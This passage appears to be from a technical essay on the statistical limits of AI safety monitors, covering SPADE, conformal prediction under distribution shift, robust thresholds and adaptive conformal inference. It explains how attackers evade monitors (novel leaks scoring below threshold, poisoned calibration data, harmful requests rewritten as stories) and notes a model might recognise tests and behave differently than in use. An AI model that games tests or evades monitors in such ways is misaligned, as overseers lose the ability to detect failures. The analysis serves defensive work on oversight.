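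Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the classifier calls it a dog. To pass the test, the altered picture must be within B of a dog picture from the training data. Let A be a distance that cat and dog pictures exceed with probability 1 − τ. The attacker must then have moved the embedding by at least A − B. If a change of size ε moves the embedding by at most Kε, it follows that

ε ≥ (A − B)/K

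With A = 0.9, B = 0.5 and K = 10, a change smaller than 0.04 cannot both fool the classifier and pass the test, except with probability τ. Larger changes may succeed.

The idea is sensible, but the proof relies on demanding assumptions. K must be known and fairly small, but for most trained networks it is unknown and can be very large. With K = 1,000, the guarantee would cover only changes smaller than 0.0004. The proof also assumes that the attacker starts from a picture in the training data. The probability 1 − τ applies to randomly chosen pictures, while an attacker can choose a picture of a cat that looks unusually like a dog. A and B come from fitted tails, so Goodfellow's remark about estimated bounds applies here too.

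The experiments used one simple attack on two collections of small photographs. When SPADE caught 95% of the attacked images, it also rejected 54% of genuine images in one collection and 53% in the other. No operator could accept a false-alarm rate that high, and the tail fit hardly improved it, since the plain distance without a tail fit rejected 54% and 56%. Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that the test tends to be too cautious.

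### How a 1% shift can undo a rare target

Conformal prediction doesn't need a tail fit, but it does need the new score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores. The total variation distance measures how badly this fails. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Call the distance between calibration and deployment ε. "The new score exceeds the threshold" is one such event, so if its probability was at most α under the old distribution,

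P(new score > threshold) ≤ α + ε

For a target of one in 10,000 and a shift of 1%, the limit is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or about one in 99. The probability almost exactly reaches this limit if 1% of deployed cases are of a new kind that always scores above the threshold. A shift that would hardly matter for a 10% target can therefore make a one-in-10,000 target about a hundred times too optimistic.

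*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same bound and states that estimating ε is impractical without knowing both distributions. Even in the simplest case, where the only change is one recognisable new kind of input, the 3/n rule requires 30,000 deployed cases without that input to show that its share is below one in 10,000. The model itself can also cause the shift if it recognises tests and behaves differently in calibration than in use.

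### False alarms and misses under attack

The effect of an attack depends on which cases the operator used for calibration. The company with the customer-file assistant used harmless replies, so its threshold controls the false-alarm rate. An attacker who tries to extract another customer's file does not change what the other customers ask, so the scores of harmless replies keep their distribution and the false-alarm rate stays where the company set it.

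The miss rate has no such protection. Suppose the company had also collected some leaks and chosen a threshold that missed only 1% of them. If an attacker finds a kind of leak that always scores below the threshold, the distance between the old leaks and the new ones is at least 0.99. The bound α + ε then allows a miss rate of 100%, which is the rate the company gets. Its reviewers would not notice, because false alarms would keep arriving at the usual rate.

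False-alarm control can also fail if an attacker tries to overwhelm the reviewers with harmless messages that score high. If the threshold is continually updated from its input, whoever supplies that input can move it. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists poisoned data among the known weaknesses of conformal guarantees.

### Weighting the calibration scores

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it by weighting each calibration case by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. Tibshirani and colleagues published this method in 2019, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The method assumes that only the mix has changed, and that each kind of input still leads to the same outcomes as before.

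Suppose 8,000 of the company's 10,000 trial replies were in German and 2,000 in French, and the two languages are now equally common. German replies get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and French ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of scores, which is usually taken to be

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

Here it falls from 10,000 to 6,400. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the coverage from one calibration set can be far from the target when this number is small.

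The sample-size limit that Pasche and colleagues tried to overcome also gets worse. The method treats the new reply's score as infinite and gives a French reply 1/4,001 of the total weight. That share is larger than the target of one in 10,000, so the threshold for French replies is infinite. The unweighted scores could just support that target.

Weighted conformal prediction requires known weights, which is the main difficulty against an attacker. A new kind of attack has zero probability in the calibration data, so no finite weight can represent it.

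Barber and colleagues developed a version for unknown changes. The operator fixes the weights in advance, usually giving recent cases more weight, and the loss of coverage is at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full sequence of data and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not weaken the guarantee. In a test on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to it.

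This works for slow drift and moderate targets. Suppose each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99. The weights then add up to about 100, so no target stricter than one in 100 gives a finite threshold. A target of one in 10,000 needs a factor of 0.9999 and a very long record. If the distribution moves by at most δ from one case to the next, the bound on the lost coverage is about 20,000δ. That bound is below one in 10,000 only if δ is less than one in 200 million.

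Letting software choose the weights from the data makes the loss of coverage harder to bound. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that the distances then can't be computed from a single stream. In an earlier test of its method on weather data, coverage was 96.6%, although the theory guaranteed 65% or less for about two-thirds of the time. An attacker can also make the theoretical bound useless, because a new kind of input may be at a distance of 1 from every recorded case, whatever weights the operator chooses.

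### Thresholds with room for small changes

Another repair assumes that the attacker can change an input only slightly. If no permitted change is larger than r, and the monitor's score has a slope of at most L, an attack can lower the score by at most Lr, so the operator lowers the alarm threshold by Lr. Suppose 99% of known failures score above 8, and an attack can lower a score by at most 3. A threshold of 5 still catches at least 99% of such failures on average, even if the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each one.

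Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. If harmless scores have an exponential tail with a scale of 1, lowering the threshold by 3 multiplies the false alarms by e³, or about 20. The guarantee also fails if the attacker makes a change larger than r, or invents a new kind of failure instead of altering a known one.

Most research on this repair concerns image classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which must be enlarged to allow for an attack. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) tested conformal methods on attacked photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Ordinary conformal sets no longer contained the true label as often as guaranteed, but the larger sets from two robust methods still did.

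The methods differ mainly in how they find the worst possible score. Some average the model's output over many noisy copies of each input, which takes a lot of memory. Others use formal verification, which needs computation that grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use networks with a known limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. They report smaller prediction sets than earlier methods on datasets up to the size of ImageNet, with almost no extra computing time. However, the operator has to use that kind of network.

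Massena and colleagues also offer an audit for operators who would rather keep their ordinary prediction sets. It calculates how far coverage could fall under attack, for every size of change at once. They found a mathematical error in an earlier guarantee of this kind, by Gendler and colleagues, which a later paper had repeated. The audit avoids this error, a form of overfitting, by using data that played no part in setting the threshold.

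*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews several ways to make the prediction sets smaller, such as training the model to produce smaller ones. One method guarantees coverage only on average over a chosen distribution of random noise. This again protects against random noise rather than deliberate attacks, since an attacker has no reason to choose changes from that distribution.

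For language models, the assumption that an attacker changes the input only slightly is usually wrong. The attacks that Google DeepMind's probe missed most often were harmful requests rewritten as stories, which differ from the originals in nearly every word. The operator would need a measure of distance under which the two versions are close and the monitor's score changes slowly. Standard attention layers make it hard to guarantee that the score changes slowly.

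### Adjusting the threshold after every error

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that assumes nothing about the data, which may even come from an adversary. It suits a river forecaster, who learns each day whether the flow exceeded the forecast limit. The forecaster aims for a miss level α but uses a working level αₜ, which changes after each round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ)

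The error is 1 if the flow exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The working level falls after an error, which raises the next limit, and rises slightly after a round without one. If the working level falls below zero, the limit becomes infinite and no error can occur. If it rises above 1, every round counts as an error. The working level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

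Adding up the changes over T rounds gives a bound that holds for any sequence of data:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.005 and both α and the starting level at one in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 201/T. Reaching a margin of 0.0001, which is as large as the target itself, takes about two million rounds, or 5,500 years of daily river forecasts.

The bound covers both too many errors and too few. With this starting level, the bound on too many errors alone is much tighter, at about αT + 1, or 201 errors in two million rounds. But the method stays within it by making the forecast limit infinite after an error. A single error lowers the working level from 0.0001 to −0.0049, and each later round raises it by only 0.0000005, so the forecast limit stays infinite for about 9,800 rounds. After one flood above the limit, the city would get no useful forecast for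 nearly 27 years.

To control misses, an operator also has to find out about them. A river gauge records every flood, but the company may never learn of a leak that its monitor missed. Without that feedback, the working level keeps rising as if the monitor had missed nothing.

Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, and an attacker can choose which rounds the monitor misses. Suppose the company handles two million requests, including 150 attacks, and the monitor misses every attack. The average error is 0.000075, below the target of 0.0001, so the guarantee still holds.
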